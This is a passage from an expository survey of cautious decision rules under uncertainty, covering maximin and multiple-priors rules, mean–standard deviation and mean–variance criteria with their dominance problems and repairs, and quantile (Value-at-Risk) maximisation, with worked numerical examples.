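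One repair is leximin, which breaks ties between worst payoffs by comparing the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. It respects dominance but violates column duplication. It ranks (2, 1) and (1, 2) equal, but if the second state is duplicated, it prefers (1, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 1). Gustafsson proved that no transitive ranking can satisfy symmetry, row adjunction, column duplication and the strict form of dominance together. Critics of Laplace's rule object that it depends on how finely one divides the states, but any rule that avoids this must therefore give up another of these conditions.

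Milnor's proof also assumes that every payoff is possible in every state. Puppe and Schlag dropped this assumption. Suppose that in a recession the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1, and in a boom 10, 20 and 25. One action pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another pays 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second because its worst payoff is 1 rather than 0. But an agent can also satisfy Milnor's axioms by ignoring the recession and comparing worst payoffs in the boom, which favours the first. Symmetry is the only axiom that compares payoffs across states, and it does not apply here because a recession payoff can never be swapped with a boom payoff. So Milnor's axioms alone do not require an agent to judge actions by a state that is bad whatever she does. Puppe and Schlag restored the uniqueness of maximin by assuming that the ranges of payoffs overlap and adding Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence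 axiom.

### A worst case over beliefs

Complete ignorance is rare. In an example from Gilboa and Marinacci, an agent knows only that state 2 is at least twice as probable as state 3. She can take C to be the set of all distributions that fit this information, which are those with p₂ ≥ 2p₃.

Savage had derived a single belief from an agent's rankings, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived a set in the same spirit. In their framework an action yields a lottery with known probabilities in each state. Mixing two actions means mixing their lotteries state by state, which is an outcome mixture if one measures payoffs in utility. Four of their six axioms are routine. The ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, it respects improvements in every state, and it does not rank everything equal. The other two do the work:

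- Certainty-independence: mixing two actions with the same constant action, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A constant action gives the same lottery in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two actions rank equal, any mixture of them ranks at least as high as either.

Ordinary independence allows any third action in the mixture, not only a constant one, so it rules out a preference for hedging. Suppose an urn holds black and red balls in unknown proportion. Let f have utility 1 if the ball is black and 0 otherwise, and let g have utility 1 if it is red and 0 otherwise. The agent ranks f and g equal. If each is mixed with g in equal parts, the first mixture is worth ½ whichever ball is drawn, while the second is still g. Ordinary independence requires her to rank these mixtures equal too, although the unknown proportion no longer affects the first. A constant action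 has the same utility in every state, so mixing with it only shifts and rescales the payoffs and cannot provide a hedge. Uncertainty aversion adds that hedging between equally good actions never makes her worse off.

To see where the set of beliefs comes from, write an action as a list a of utilities, one per state, and let I(a) be the sure utility that she ranks equal to it. From certainty-independence it follows that I(λa) = λI(a) for any positive λ, and that I(a + k) = I(a) + k, where a + k adds k to the utility in every state. Uncertainty aversion then gives

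I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

A mean would satisfy this with equality. The inequality makes I concave, so for any action b there is a plane that touches the graph of I at b and is nowhere below the graph. The height of the plane is a weighted sum of the utilities. The weights cannot be negative, because I never falls when utilities rise, and they add up to 1, because adding k to every utility raises I by k, so they form a probability distribution. The mean of any action a under this distribution is at least I(a), with equality when a is b. Repeating this for every b gives a collection of distributions, and I(a) is the lowest mean of a under any of them.

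With two states, we can draw the result by plotting utility in state 1 against utility in state 2. An expected-utility maximiser has straight, parallel indifference curves. An agent whose probabilities for state 1 run from 0.3 to 0.7 has curves made of two straight pieces that meet at a kink where the two utilities are equal, because she uses 0.3 for actions that do better in state 1 and 0.7 for actions that do worse there. The kink disappears, and C shrinks to a single distribution, exactly when she satisfies ordinary independence.

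Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so the probability of drawing red is 1/3. Let b be the probability of drawing black, let C contain every value of b from 1/3 − e to 1/3 + e, and let winning have utility 1.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value in C |
|---|---|---|
| On red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On black | b | 1/3 − e |
| On red or yellow | 1 − b | 2/3 − e |
| On black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

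For any e above zero, she prefers a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow, as Ellsberg's subjects did. She judges the bet on black as if black balls were scarce and the bet on red or yellow as if black balls were plentiful, so no single belief reproduces her choices. If she considers every composition of the urn possible, e is 1/3 and the bet on black is worth nothing to her. Ellsberg's rule, which gives weight ρ to a best estimate, is the case e = (1 − ρ)/3. She would also rather pick between black and yellow by tossing a fair coin after the draw than bet on either colour outright, because the coin toss guarantees her a 1/3 chance of winning.

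### The disaster that decides everything

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) gave the classic objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. In his example, someone in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only by flying there. The worst that can happen if she flies is that she dies, so under maximin she should stay, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the job. By the same reasoning she could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought it irrational to make behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely event, however little probability one gives it, and saw this as a failure of continuity.

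In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls recommended maximin only for a particular kind of choice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thought the rule fitted that choice because they could not estimate their chances, would care little for gains above a secure minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes that other principles might bring. Harsanyi replied that they should assume they had an equal chance of being anyone, and so maximise average utility. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separated the principle that a just society favours its worst-off members from the rule for choice under uncertainty, and defended the first without relying on the second. If that defence works, the example of the flight to Chicago is still a very good objection to Wald's rule as a general guide, but not to Rawls's view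 of justice.

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if he loses. Whichever bet she takes, she acts as if her chance of winning it were at least one half. Likewise, he wrote, a follower of maximin acts as if the worst case had a probability of one, or nearly one.

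This argument fails once there is a third option. Suppose she can also have $40 for certain, her utility is proportional to money, and her probabilities that the candidate wins run from 0.3 to 0.7. Judged by its worst case, each bet is worth $30 to her, so she takes the $40. No single belief can explain that choice, since any belief makes one of the bets worth at least $50. An agent who follows Wald would take even a sure dollar over either bet, because she treats defeat as certain when she considers one bet and victory as certain when she considers the other. Her choice may be unwise, but it doesn't come from an exaggerated belief about the election.

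The flight example needs a different answer, and one is to use Wald's rule only when there are no usable probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci note that computer scientists typically analyse an algorithm's complexity by its worst case, because an average would depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs. The job-seeker, however, knows that the chance of a crash is tiny, even if she doesn't know the exact figure, and Wald's rule makes no use of that knowledge.

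Hurwicz's weighting helps less than one might expect, because the choice can depend on two remote states instead of the one that matters under Wald's rule. If the New York job has a utility of 40, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000, a follower of Hurwicz gets on the plane only when h is above 0.99994. Anyone that optimistic would accept almost any gamble with a decent prize. In the four-action problem, she chooses D whenever h is above 1/14, however improbable state 4 is.

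Restricting the set of beliefs does better. With the same utilities, a follower of the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule takes the Chicago job as long as the highest crash probability in C is below about 6 in 100,000. In the four-action problem, suppose that she starts from the stated probabilities μ but gives weight ε to the possibility that they are wrong, and let C contain every distribution (1 − ε)μ + εQ, where Q can be any distribution at all. With utility equal to payoff, the value of an action is

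(1 − ε) × mean payoff + ε × worst payoff.

She picks B if ε is below 1%, D if it is between 1% and about 14%, C if it is between about 14% and about 64%, and A if it is higher. She therefore has to give nearly two thirds of the weight to the worst case before she agrees with Wald's maximin rule.

The axioms do not determine ε, so choosing the width of the set brings back some of the arbitrariness of picking a single belief. But a rough choice of ε is often enough. Here, C is the best action for any ε between 14% and 64%.

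## Mean minus standard deviation

An agent can be cautious without looking for the worst case. She can take the mean payoff under her single belief and subtract a penalty for how far the payoffs scatter around it:

ρ(μ, a) = E[u(x)] − β SD[g(x)].

Here E is the mean under μ, and SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The number β, zero or more, sets the size of the penalty. The functions u and g may differ, so she can value one feature of the outcome and dislike variation in another. In the plain case both are simply the payoff, and the value is m − βs, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. With β = 1, the four actions have these values:

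| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 52 | 34.9 | 17.1 |
| C | 47.75 | 6.6 | 41.1 |
| D | 51 | 86.1 | −35.1 |

She picks C. She would pick B if β were below about 0.15, and A if it were above about 2.7. She would not pick D for any β, because B has both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation.

### Portfolios and their two numbers

Johnstone and Lindley note that the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti formalised the trade-off between mean and spread in 1940, before Markowitz built portfolio theory on it. Markowitz's investor first discards every portfolio for which another is better on one of these measures and no worse on the other. The remaining portfolios form the efficient frontier, and she chooses one according to her attitude to risk.

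The rule is appealing partly because the mean and standard deviation are easy to estimate, plot and argue about. The economist James Tobin doubted that a businessman would welcome the advice that "he should consult his utility and his subjective probabilities and then maximize".

The rule also rewards diversification. The standard deviation of an outcome mixture is never more than the average of the standard deviations of its parts, and it is usually less. If an investor splits her money equally among n independent investments, each with standard deviation s, her portfolio has a standard deviation of s/√n. Holding B and D in equal parts gives a standard deviation of 48.6, compared with their average of 60.5, while a coin toss between them gives 65.7. The mean is linear in beliefs but the standard deviation is concave in them, so an agent who follows the rule never values a probability mixture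 above the average value of its parts.

An investor needs only the variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair to compute the spread of any portfolio. An asset's contribution to risk therefore depends mostly on how it moves with the others. Even an asset with a negative expected return can be worth buying if it pays off when the rest do badly. Outside portfolios, the computation can be much harder. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, notes that simple problems with a mean-variance objective can be NP-hard even when maximising the mean alone would be easy. No efficient method is known for solving NP-hard problems.

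### Standard deviation or variance

Much of this literature ranks actions by m − κs², where s² is the variance. Both rules favour high means and low spread, but they behave differently when the stakes change.

Standard deviation has the same unit as the payoff, so β has no unit. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every value by ten and does not change the ranking. Variance is in squared units, so κ has units of one over money, and rescaling the payoffs can change the ranking. With κ = 0.01, an agent picks C in the four-action problem, but if every payoff is a tenth as large, she picks B.

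The mean-variance and mean-standard deviation rules differ most sharply for small risks. Suppose an agent with no other risks may take any share t of a gamble with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Under m − κs², the share is worth t − 4κt², which is positive for small t, so she always takes some. Under m − βs, it is worth t(1 − 2β), so she takes nothing if β is above 0.5 and as much as she can get if β is below 0.5. Taking nothing looks like the caution of someone who dislikes any departure from certainty. Taking as much as she can get is hard to defend as caution, since no amount of exposure makes her stop.

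### Axioms for a penalty on spread

Grant and Polak (2011), in *Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion*, axiomatised a broad family of rules of the form

V = m − δ(d),

where m is the mean utility, d lists how far the utility in each state lies from m, and δ measures dispersion. The main axiom is in the title. If the agent gains the same utility in every state, the amount of mean utility she would give up to be rid of all uncertainty does not change. That amount is δ(d). The family includes the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule.

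Chambers, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *A Two-Parameter Model of Dispersion Aversion*, place further restrictions on δ. Doubling the deviations must double δ, reversing their signs must leave it unchanged, and the dispersion of a sum can't exceed the sum of the dispersions. Standard deviation satisfies these axioms, but so do the mean absolute deviation and other common measures, so the axioms support a penalty on dispersion without singling out standard deviation. Chambers and colleagues also doubt the constant premium, because richer people tend to care less about a given monetary risk, and agents with a higher mean utility might likewise care less about a given dispersion of utility.

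*Mean-Variance Utility* (Nakamura, 2015) gives a derivation for the standard deviation itself. It goes roughly as follows, where a fair gamble is one with a mean of zero.

1. Among gambles with the same mean, the agent satisfies independence and a form of continuity. She therefore ranks those gambles by expected utility, though her utility function may differ from one mean to another.
2. She ranks a fair gamble equal to its mirror image, in which gains become losses and losses become gains. Each utility function is then symmetric around its mean.
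3. A fair coin will add or subtract a fixed sum, and she must attach one gamble to the winning side and another to the losing side. She prefers to put the gamble with the higher mean on the losing side, and does not care if the means are equal. This makes the utility functions quadratic, so among gambles with equal means she prefers the one with less variance.
4. Every gamble has a sure equivalent, and adding the same sum to every payoff of a gamble improves it. Her value is then some function that rises with the mean and falls with the variance.
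5. The sure equivalent of a fair gamble, as a change in wealth, does not depend on how rich she is (constant absolute risk aversion). With slightly stronger continuity, the value becomes the mean minus a penalty that depends only on the variance.
6. Multiplying a fair gamble by any positive number multiplies its sure equivalent by the same number (constant proportional risk aversion). Doubling a gamble doubles s, so it must double the penalty, and the penalty is therefore βs.

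If we instead replace the last condition with the requirement that adding an independent gamble to her wealth never changes her attitude to another gamble, the rule becomes m − κs². The penalty has to be proportional to the variance because variances of independent gambles add up and standard deviations do not.

The mirror-image condition is the easiest to doubt. Suppose one gamble has a 1% chance of losing 99 and a 99% chance of gaining 1, and its mirror image has a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1. Both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 10, so every rule in this family ranks them equally. But the first resembles selling insurance and the second resembles buying a lottery ticket, and many people would like one and refuse the other.

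A different route to the variance appeared in November 2026. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, introduced an axiom called Equal-Mean Randomization. In terms of payoffs, it says that a fair coin toss between two gambles with the same mean is worth at least the average of their values. They combine it with three others:

- A sure payoff is worth its amount.
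- Spreading a gamble out around the same mean never improves it.
- If a coin decides between two gambles, and the agent can also arrange a side bet on the coin, the best side bet brings the value up to the average of the two (Fair-Coin Compensation).

Only the rules m − κs², with κ zero or more, satisfy all four axioms. A coin toss between a sure 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 10 shows why standard deviation fails. The toss has a variance of 50, which is the average of the two options' variances, 0 and 100. Its standard deviation is 7.1, which is more than the average of their standard deviations, 0 and 10, so an agent who uses m − s values the toss at −7.1 instead of −5. Blier-Wong and colleagues also proved that a rule satisfying all four axioms respects dominance only if κ is zero.

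### When more money makes an action worse

Nakamura's fourth step requires that more money in every state be an improvement, but it doesn't require the same of more money in only one state. Suppose that C pays 250 in state 4 instead of 50, and nothing else changes. Its mean rises from 47.75 to 57.75, but its standard deviation rises from 6.6 to 44.6, so with β = 1 its value falls from 41.1 to about 13.2. Improving C in one state therefore makes the agent switch from C to A, which pays a sure 30.

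To see where this starts, raise the payoff x in a state of probability p by a small amount t. The mean rises by pt, and the standard deviation changes by pt(x − m)/s. The value therefore changes by

pt(1 − β(x − m)/s),

which is negative once x exceeds the mean by more than s/β. For C this happens when the payoff in state 4 passes about 55, and once it passes about 147 the agent prefers A.

Action D is an even clearer case. Its value is −35.1, although it never pays less than 0, so an agent who owned D would pay someone up to 35 to take it away. A smaller β does not remove the problem. A free ticket that wins a prize with probability p, and otherwise pays nothing, has a negative value whenever p is below β²/(1 + β²), and a larger prize then makes the value more negative. This threshold is one half for β = 1 and about 1% for β = 0.1.

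In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used this kind of example to argue generally against such rules. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets. Both pay −5 if a fair coin lands tails, but on heads one pays 25 and the other pays 45. The 25 ticket has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, while the 45 ticket has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25. Anyone who likes money would prefer the 45 ticket, since it pays more on heads and the same on tails. Yet with β = 1 the rule values both tickets at −5, because it treats an extra 10 of mean as fair compensation for an extra 10 of standard deviation, as an investor might well do.

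Borch showed how to construct such a pair of lotteries from any two combinations of mean and standard deviation where both numbers differ. The two lotteries share one payoff and its probability, and differ only in the size of the other payoff. This shows that no sensible agent is indifferent between every pair of lotteries with those two combinations, but she could still be indifferent between some of them. So Borch went too far, as Johnstone and Lindley say, in concluding that indifference curves for mean and standard deviation cannot exist.

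In reply, Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat propose deleting dominated gambles first and applying the mean and variance to the rest. This solves the problem with the two tickets but not the one with C, because deleting dominated options cannot correct the ranking of those that remain. If the original C and the improved C are both available, she deletes the original and then chooses A, the sure 30, over the improved C, even though the improved C is better than the original, which she ranked above A.

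### Agreement with expected utility

The economist David Baron answered Borch in 1977 by asking which expected-utility maximisers care only about mean and variance. If the rule must cover all gambles, the only ones are those with quadratic utility, u(x) = 2ax − x², whose expected utility is

2am − m² − s².

This utility rises until the payoff reaches a and falls after that. An agent with quadratic utility ranks Borch's two tickets equal only if 25 and 45 have the same utility, which puts her peak at 35, so she would rather have 35 than 45. Baron excludes all gambles that can pay more than a, which rules out Borch's examples. Limiting only the mean to below a isn't enough, because a single possible payoff above a can bring the problem back. Johnstone and Lindley concede that this restriction may bother critics, since investors may be most interested in the analysis when payoffs are high.

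Baron's defence does not apply to m − βs, which violates independence even in this case. With β = 1, each of Borch's tickets is worth −5, but a coin toss between them is worth −6.2.

Restricting the gambles can also make expected utility depend only on the mean and standard deviation. If every available payoff has the form k + bZ, with the same random quantity Z and different constants k and b (a location-scale family), its mean and standard deviation determine its whole distribution. Normal distributions are the standard example. For the agent with u(x) = −exp(−x/50), the certainty equivalent of a normally distributed payoff is exactly m − s²/100, a mean-variance rule.

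Among normal distributions, m − βs never violates dominance, because one normal distribution dominates another only if it has a higher mean and the same standard deviation. The rule still differs from expected utility, because under a smooth utility function the deduction for a small risk shrinks in proportion to s², while this rule deducts βs. John Chipman showed in 1973 which indifference curves over normal gambles come from a utility function, and Johnstone and Lindley point out that textbooks often draw plausible curves that don't come from one.

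Real investments may not be close enough to normal. A coin toss between two different normal gambles is not normal. Chipman and Baron argued that a risk-averse investor who can buy fractions of assets can ignore such mixtures, because she would rather hold some of each asset than toss a coin between them. But she may not be able to avoid them. For example, the value of a firm awaiting a lawsuit's result has one distribution if the firm wins and another if it loses.

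### A worst case over nearby beliefs

Mean minus standard deviation coincides with maximin over a wide range of gambles. Suppose the agent does not fully trust her belief μ, so she considers every belief Q within distance β of it. The distance from μ to Q is the square root of the chi-square divergence, Σ μ(ω)h(ω)², where h(ω) is the proportional change in the probability of ω, so that Q(ω) = μ(ω)(1 + h(ω)).

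The changes in probability must add up to zero, so the mean payoff under Q is

m + Σ μ(ω) h(ω) (x(ω, a) − m).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum cannot be lower than minus the distance times s, so the mean under Q is at least m − βs. It reaches this bound when

h(ω) = −β(x(ω, a) − m)/s,

which takes probability from the good states and gives it to the bad ones, in proportion to how far each payoff lies from the mean. This works as long as no probability becomes negative, which requires every h(ω) to be at least −1. So no payoff may exceed the mean by more than s/β. Within that limit, m − βs is exactly the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule with this ball of beliefs as its set.

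For action B with β = 1, under the worst belief in the ball, the probability of the disaster rises from 5% to about 27% and the mean payoff is 17.1. For D and the improved C, matching the formula's value would require a negative probability for state 4, so no belief in the ball gives a mean that low. This is why D's value can be below its worst payoff.

The limit is the same one beyond which a larger payoff can lower m − βs. Within it dominance is safe, meaning that m − βs never ranks an action below one it dominates. Only the dominating action has to meet the limit. Its m − βs then equals its worst-case mean, which is at least as high as the worst-case mean of any action it dominates, and the dominated action's m − βs can't exceed its own worst-case mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, proved a related result for second-order stochastic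 dominance, which holds when every expected-utility maximiser with an increasing concave utility function ranks one gamble at least as high as another. If both gambles are within the limit, m − βs respects that ranking too. For symmetric distributions, any β up to 1 is safe.

This may explain why the flaw has caused so little trouble in finance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a 1972 study in which Porter and Gaumnitz compared more than 900 portfolios of randomly chosen securities. Choosing by mean and variance gave similar results to choosing by second-order dominance. The main difference was that the mean-variance method kept some portfolios with low means and low variances that the dominance test rejected. A diversified portfolio of shares rarely resembles D, so these results offer no reassurance about long shots, such as a research project that will probably fail.

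The derivation above follows *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016), which works with losses and aims to account for sampling error. A mean estimated from n observations can be off by an amount proportional to s/√n. Subtracting a multiple of that amount guards against choosing an action that did well in the sample only by chance. β then represents an allowance for sampling error, so it should shrink as the number of observations grows. In the paper's classification experiments, minimising the worst-case loss improved accuracy on rare classes while slightly reducing it on common ones.

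According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, most smooth measures of the distance between beliefs give approximately the same formula as chi-square when the set is small and the payoffs are bounded.

### Two repairs

An obvious fix is to use the worst-case mean itself, even where it differs from m − βs. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that this version penalises only downside risk. It can also be easier to compute, because taking the worst case over means preserves the concavity of the payoffs, which a penalty on standard deviation can destroy.

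The same repair can be described as letting the agent throw away part of any payoff and giving each action the highest value of m − βs that she can reach by doing so. With the improved C, she would throw away everything above about 55 in state 4, which gives a value of 41.2. Applied to mean-variance, this repair gives the monotone mean-variance rule that Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues introduced. *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (2019) defines it as the monotone hull of the mean-variance rule. The rule agrees with m − κs² wherever that formula respects dominance, and *Continuous Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Preferences with Quadratic Penalty* (Trybuła and Zawisza, 2014) describes it as the best approximation among rules that respect dominance everywhere.

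The other repair counts only deviations below the mean. The standard semideviation is the square root of the average of (m − x)², where this term is set to zero for payoffs above the mean. Markowitz suggested its square, the semivariance, in 1959. The table shows both repairs with β = 1.

| Action | Mean − SD | Worst-case mean | Mean − semideviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 17.1 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
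| C | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| C with 250 in state 4 | 13.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| D | −35.1 | 16.1 | 26.3 |

Under both repairs the agent keeps choosing C after it improves. For any β up to 1, extra money can't lower an option's score under the semideviation rule. If extra money in some states raises the mean by k, no shortfall below the mean grows by more than k, so the semideviation grows by at most k. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that the rule also respects second-order dominance for these values of β, and that no higher limit works for all distributions.

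Under the worst-case mean, the agent does not care whether C pays 55 or a million in state 4, so she respects dominance only in the weak sense that she never ranks the better action lower. Under the semideviation rule, the extra money always raises C's score, but only very slightly when β is 1 and the prize is improbable.

A simpler penalty, the average shortfall below the mean, is easy to compute but can be the same for gambles with very different risks. An even chance of winning or losing 20 has an average shortfall of 10, and so does a gamble with a 1% chance of winning 1,000, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise no change. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński suggest using standard deviation to break such ties. *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* applies the average shortfall to utilities instead of money, with a weight between −1 and 1. This rule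 respects first-order dominance and can produce the choices in Allais's problem.

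## Value-at-Risk: judging an action by one quantile

An agent can also be cautious by asking what payoff she can count on in all but the worst 10% of cases, and taking the action for which that payoff is highest. For a general tail level α, the value of an action is

ρ(μ, a) = the largest q such that the probability of getting less than q is at most α.

This number is the α-quantile of the payoff. To find it, she lists the payoffs from worst to best and adds up their probabilities until the total exceeds α. The payoff at which this happens is the quantile.

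Banks report the quantile with its sign reversed, as a loss. Firms typically use the 1st or 5th percentile, according to *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (De Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020). Oil executives ask for a well's P90, the output it has a 90% chance of exceeding, which is the 10% quantile of its output.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, writes τ for α and lets it take any value from 0 to 1. The table gives the four actions' quantiles over that whole range.

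| Action | α below 5% | 5% to 20% | 20% to 95% | Above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | −100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40 | 420 |

At α = 10% the values are 30, 60, 45 and 0, so she picks B. The first column holds the worst payoffs and the last column the best, so the rule matches maximin at the lowest α and maximax (choosing the action with the best possible payoff) at the highest. Hurwicz's rule also ranges from maximin to maximax, but it uses only the best and worst payoffs, while the quantiles in between depend on the probabilities. She does not choose C at any α, because A has a higher quantile when α is below 5% and B has a higher one when α is above 5%.

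When α is exactly 5%, B's value depends on the definition. The definition above gives 60, but Rostek uses the smallest payoff z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least α, which gives −100. The two definitions differ only when the running total of probabilities equals α.

Rostek also points out that practitioners usually treat Value-at-Risk as a limit rather than something to maximise. They rule out options whose quantile is too low, then choose the one with the highest mean from the rest. The two uses can lead to different choices. At α = 1%, an agent who maximises the quantile picks A, while one who only requires it to be at least zero rules out B and picks D, which has the highest remaining mean.

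### A rule that needs only a ranking

The economist Charles Manski gave the rule its first full analysis in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986). He asked whether an agent could choose sensibly under uncertainty if her utilities expressed only which outcomes she prefers, and not by how much. She can do so by ranking actions by a quantile of their payoffs, because applying any strictly increasing function m to the payoffs leaves the ranking unchanged. A payoff is below t exactly when m of that payoff is below m(t), so the quantile of the transformed payoffs is m of the original quantile. Since m is strictly increasing, the transformed quantiles rank the actions in the same order.

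This is useful when outcomes have an order but no natural size. Rostek's examples include careers, letter grades and online ratings. Suppose one restaurant is always good, while another is excellent 70% of the time and poor otherwise. If poor has utility 0 and excellent has utility 1, an expected-utility maximiser needs to know whether the utility of good is above 0.7. A quantile maximiser can choose without knowing this, picking the reliable restaurant if α is below 30% and the other one if α is above 30%. An adviser could also use the rule for a group of people who agree only that more is better.

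Manski and Mullahy (2025) emphasise in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* that the quantile also exists when the mean does not. The coin game that troubled Nicholas Bernoulli has an infinite mean, but it is worth $1 to an agent with α = 10% and only $8 to one with α = 90%.

Extreme values do not move a quantile, and Rostek shows that this can discourage lying. For example, a planner asks citizens how dense a highway network they want. If he builds the average of their answers, people who want slightly less than the average have a reason to answer "none", to pull the result towards what they want. If he builds the median, nobody gains by exaggerating. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare for every population size, even though the planner aimed to maximise total utility.

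Some problems are also easier to solve with quantiles. In Manski's example, a person pays a cost c for each of n independent offers and keeps the best one. If H(t) is the probability that a single offer is at most t, the probability that all n are at most t is H(t)ⁿ. With offers spread evenly between 0 and 100 and a cost of 4 each, the α-quantile of her net payoff is

100α^(1/n) − 4n.

She asks for six offers if α is 10%, four if it is 50% and two if it is 90%. A more cautious searcher asks for more offers because they protect her against a run of bad ones. Manski points out that the mean of the best offer usually depends on H and n in a much more complicated way.

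### From rankings to quantiles

Manski proposed the rule without deriving it from axioms. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved that it is essentially the only rule of its kind. Suppose a rule gives each lottery a value in the same units as the payoffs, and satisfies three conditions:

- Ordinal covariance: if a continuous, strictly increasing function φ transforms every payoff, the value changes from v to φ(v).
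- Weak dominance: a lottery is worth at least as much as any lottery it first-order stochastically dominates.
- A weak form of continuity.

Then the rule is a quantile. For lotteries with finitely many payoffs, one can see why in three steps.

1. The value must be one of the lottery's own payoffs. Otherwise some φ would leave all the payoffs where they are but move the value, and the same lottery would have two values.
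2. Take a lottery that pays x with probability p and a larger sum y otherwise. Its value is x or y. Which of them it is depends only on p, because some φ turns any such pair of payoffs into any other. By dominance, the value is y when p is small and x when p is large. Let α be the probability at which it switches.
3. In a longer lottery, let z be the payoff at which the running total of probabilities passes α. Lower every payoff below z to the worst payoff, and every payoff above z to z itself. The result has two payoffs, and by step 2 it is worth z. Now go back to the original lottery and raise every payoff below z to z, and every payoff above z to the best payoff. This is also worth z. The original lottery dominates the lowered one and the raised one dominates it, so it must be worth z too.

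The continuity condition decides what happens when a total equals α exactly.

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, reduced the list to a single condition for rules that depend only on the lottery. They required covariance for every continuous increasing φ, including those with flat stretches that turn several payoffs into one. Weak dominance then follows, partly because if φ never lowers a payoff, the value changes from v to φ(v), which is at least v. Most of the proof consists of extending this to every kind of improvement. They also showed that if the condition covers decreasing functions as well, only the median satisfies it, at least for distributions without gaps.

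Ordinal covariance is a natural condition for restaurant ratings but a very strong one for money. If φ multiplies every loss by a hundred and leaves positive amounts unchanged, the value of B at α = 10% is still 60, and covariance requires the same of any rule that valued B at 60 before the change.

### The pivotal event

These theorems start from given probabilities. Rostek instead derived both α and the agent's belief from her choices, as Savage had done for expected utility, using five axioms:

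- Ordering: her ranking of actions is complete and transitive.
- Non-degeneracy: she does not rank all actions equal.
- Pivotal monotonicity: every action has a pivotal event, on which its payoff is constant. Her ranking depends on the payoff there, and changing the other payoffs makes no difference as long as the worse ones stay no better than it and the better ones no worse.
- Comparative probability: suppose she would rather have the larger of two prizes on event E and the smaller on event F than the reverse. Changing the payoffs outside E and F never makes her strictly prefer the reverse.
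- Event continuity: strict preferences between simple bets survive a small enough change in the events.

Action C illustrates pivotal events. It pays 20 in state 1, 45 in state 2 and 50 in states 3 and 4. For an agent with α = 10%, state 2 is pivotal. She is indifferent between C and an action that pays −1,000 in state 1, 45 in state 2 and a million in the other two states. She prefers an action that pays 46 in state 2 to C, however the payoffs in the other states change within their limits. For an agent who maximises the median, states 3 and 4 together are the pivotal event of C.

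Savage finds out which of two events someone thinks more probable by letting her choose which one carries a prize, but this does not work here. Suppose E has probability 0.3 and F has 0.2. A median maximiser is indifferent between the two bets, because she would probably lose either one. Rostek solves this by adding a third event G to both bets. If G has probability 0.25 and does not overlap with E or F, the bets win with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and she prefers the first. Comparisons like this determine a unique belief whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1, but not when α is 0 or 1, because the agent's choices then depend only on which events are possible.

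The comparative probability axiom makes her beliefs add up as probabilities should. Without it, the other four axioms still yield a quantile rule, but one that uses a capacity instead of a probability distribution. A capacity gives an event at least as much weight as any event it contains, but the weights of disjoint events need not sum to the weight of their union. Chambers also derived capacities in *Quantiles and Medians*, but from ordinal covariance and monotonicity, with no probabilities given.

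### The tail level as an attitude to risk

If only the order of outcomes matters, α must express caution, because the curvature of u cannot. Manski calls one lottery riskier than another if, for some payoff s, it is at least as likely as the other to fall short of each level below s and to exceed each level above s. B is riskier than A in this sense. An agent with α below 5% chooses A, and one with α above 5% chooses B. In general, if an agent prefers the less risky of two such lotteries, every agent with a lower α finds it at least as good as the riskier one. The usual comparison under expected utility requires the two lotteries to have the same mean, but this one does not.

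Rostek describes this as an attitude to downside risk that is the same at all stakes and wealth levels and ranks all quantile maximisers from most to least cautious. Manski gives another way to understand α. The α-quantile is the best forecast of the payoff for someone who minds each unit of overestimation (1 − α)/α times as much as a unit of underestimation, or nine times as much when α = 10%.

But a low α does not guarantee risk aversion in the ordinary sense. An agent with α = 10% would turn down a sure 59 to keep B, whose mean is only 52. Manski saw no compelling reason to call any particular quantile risk-neutral, even the median.

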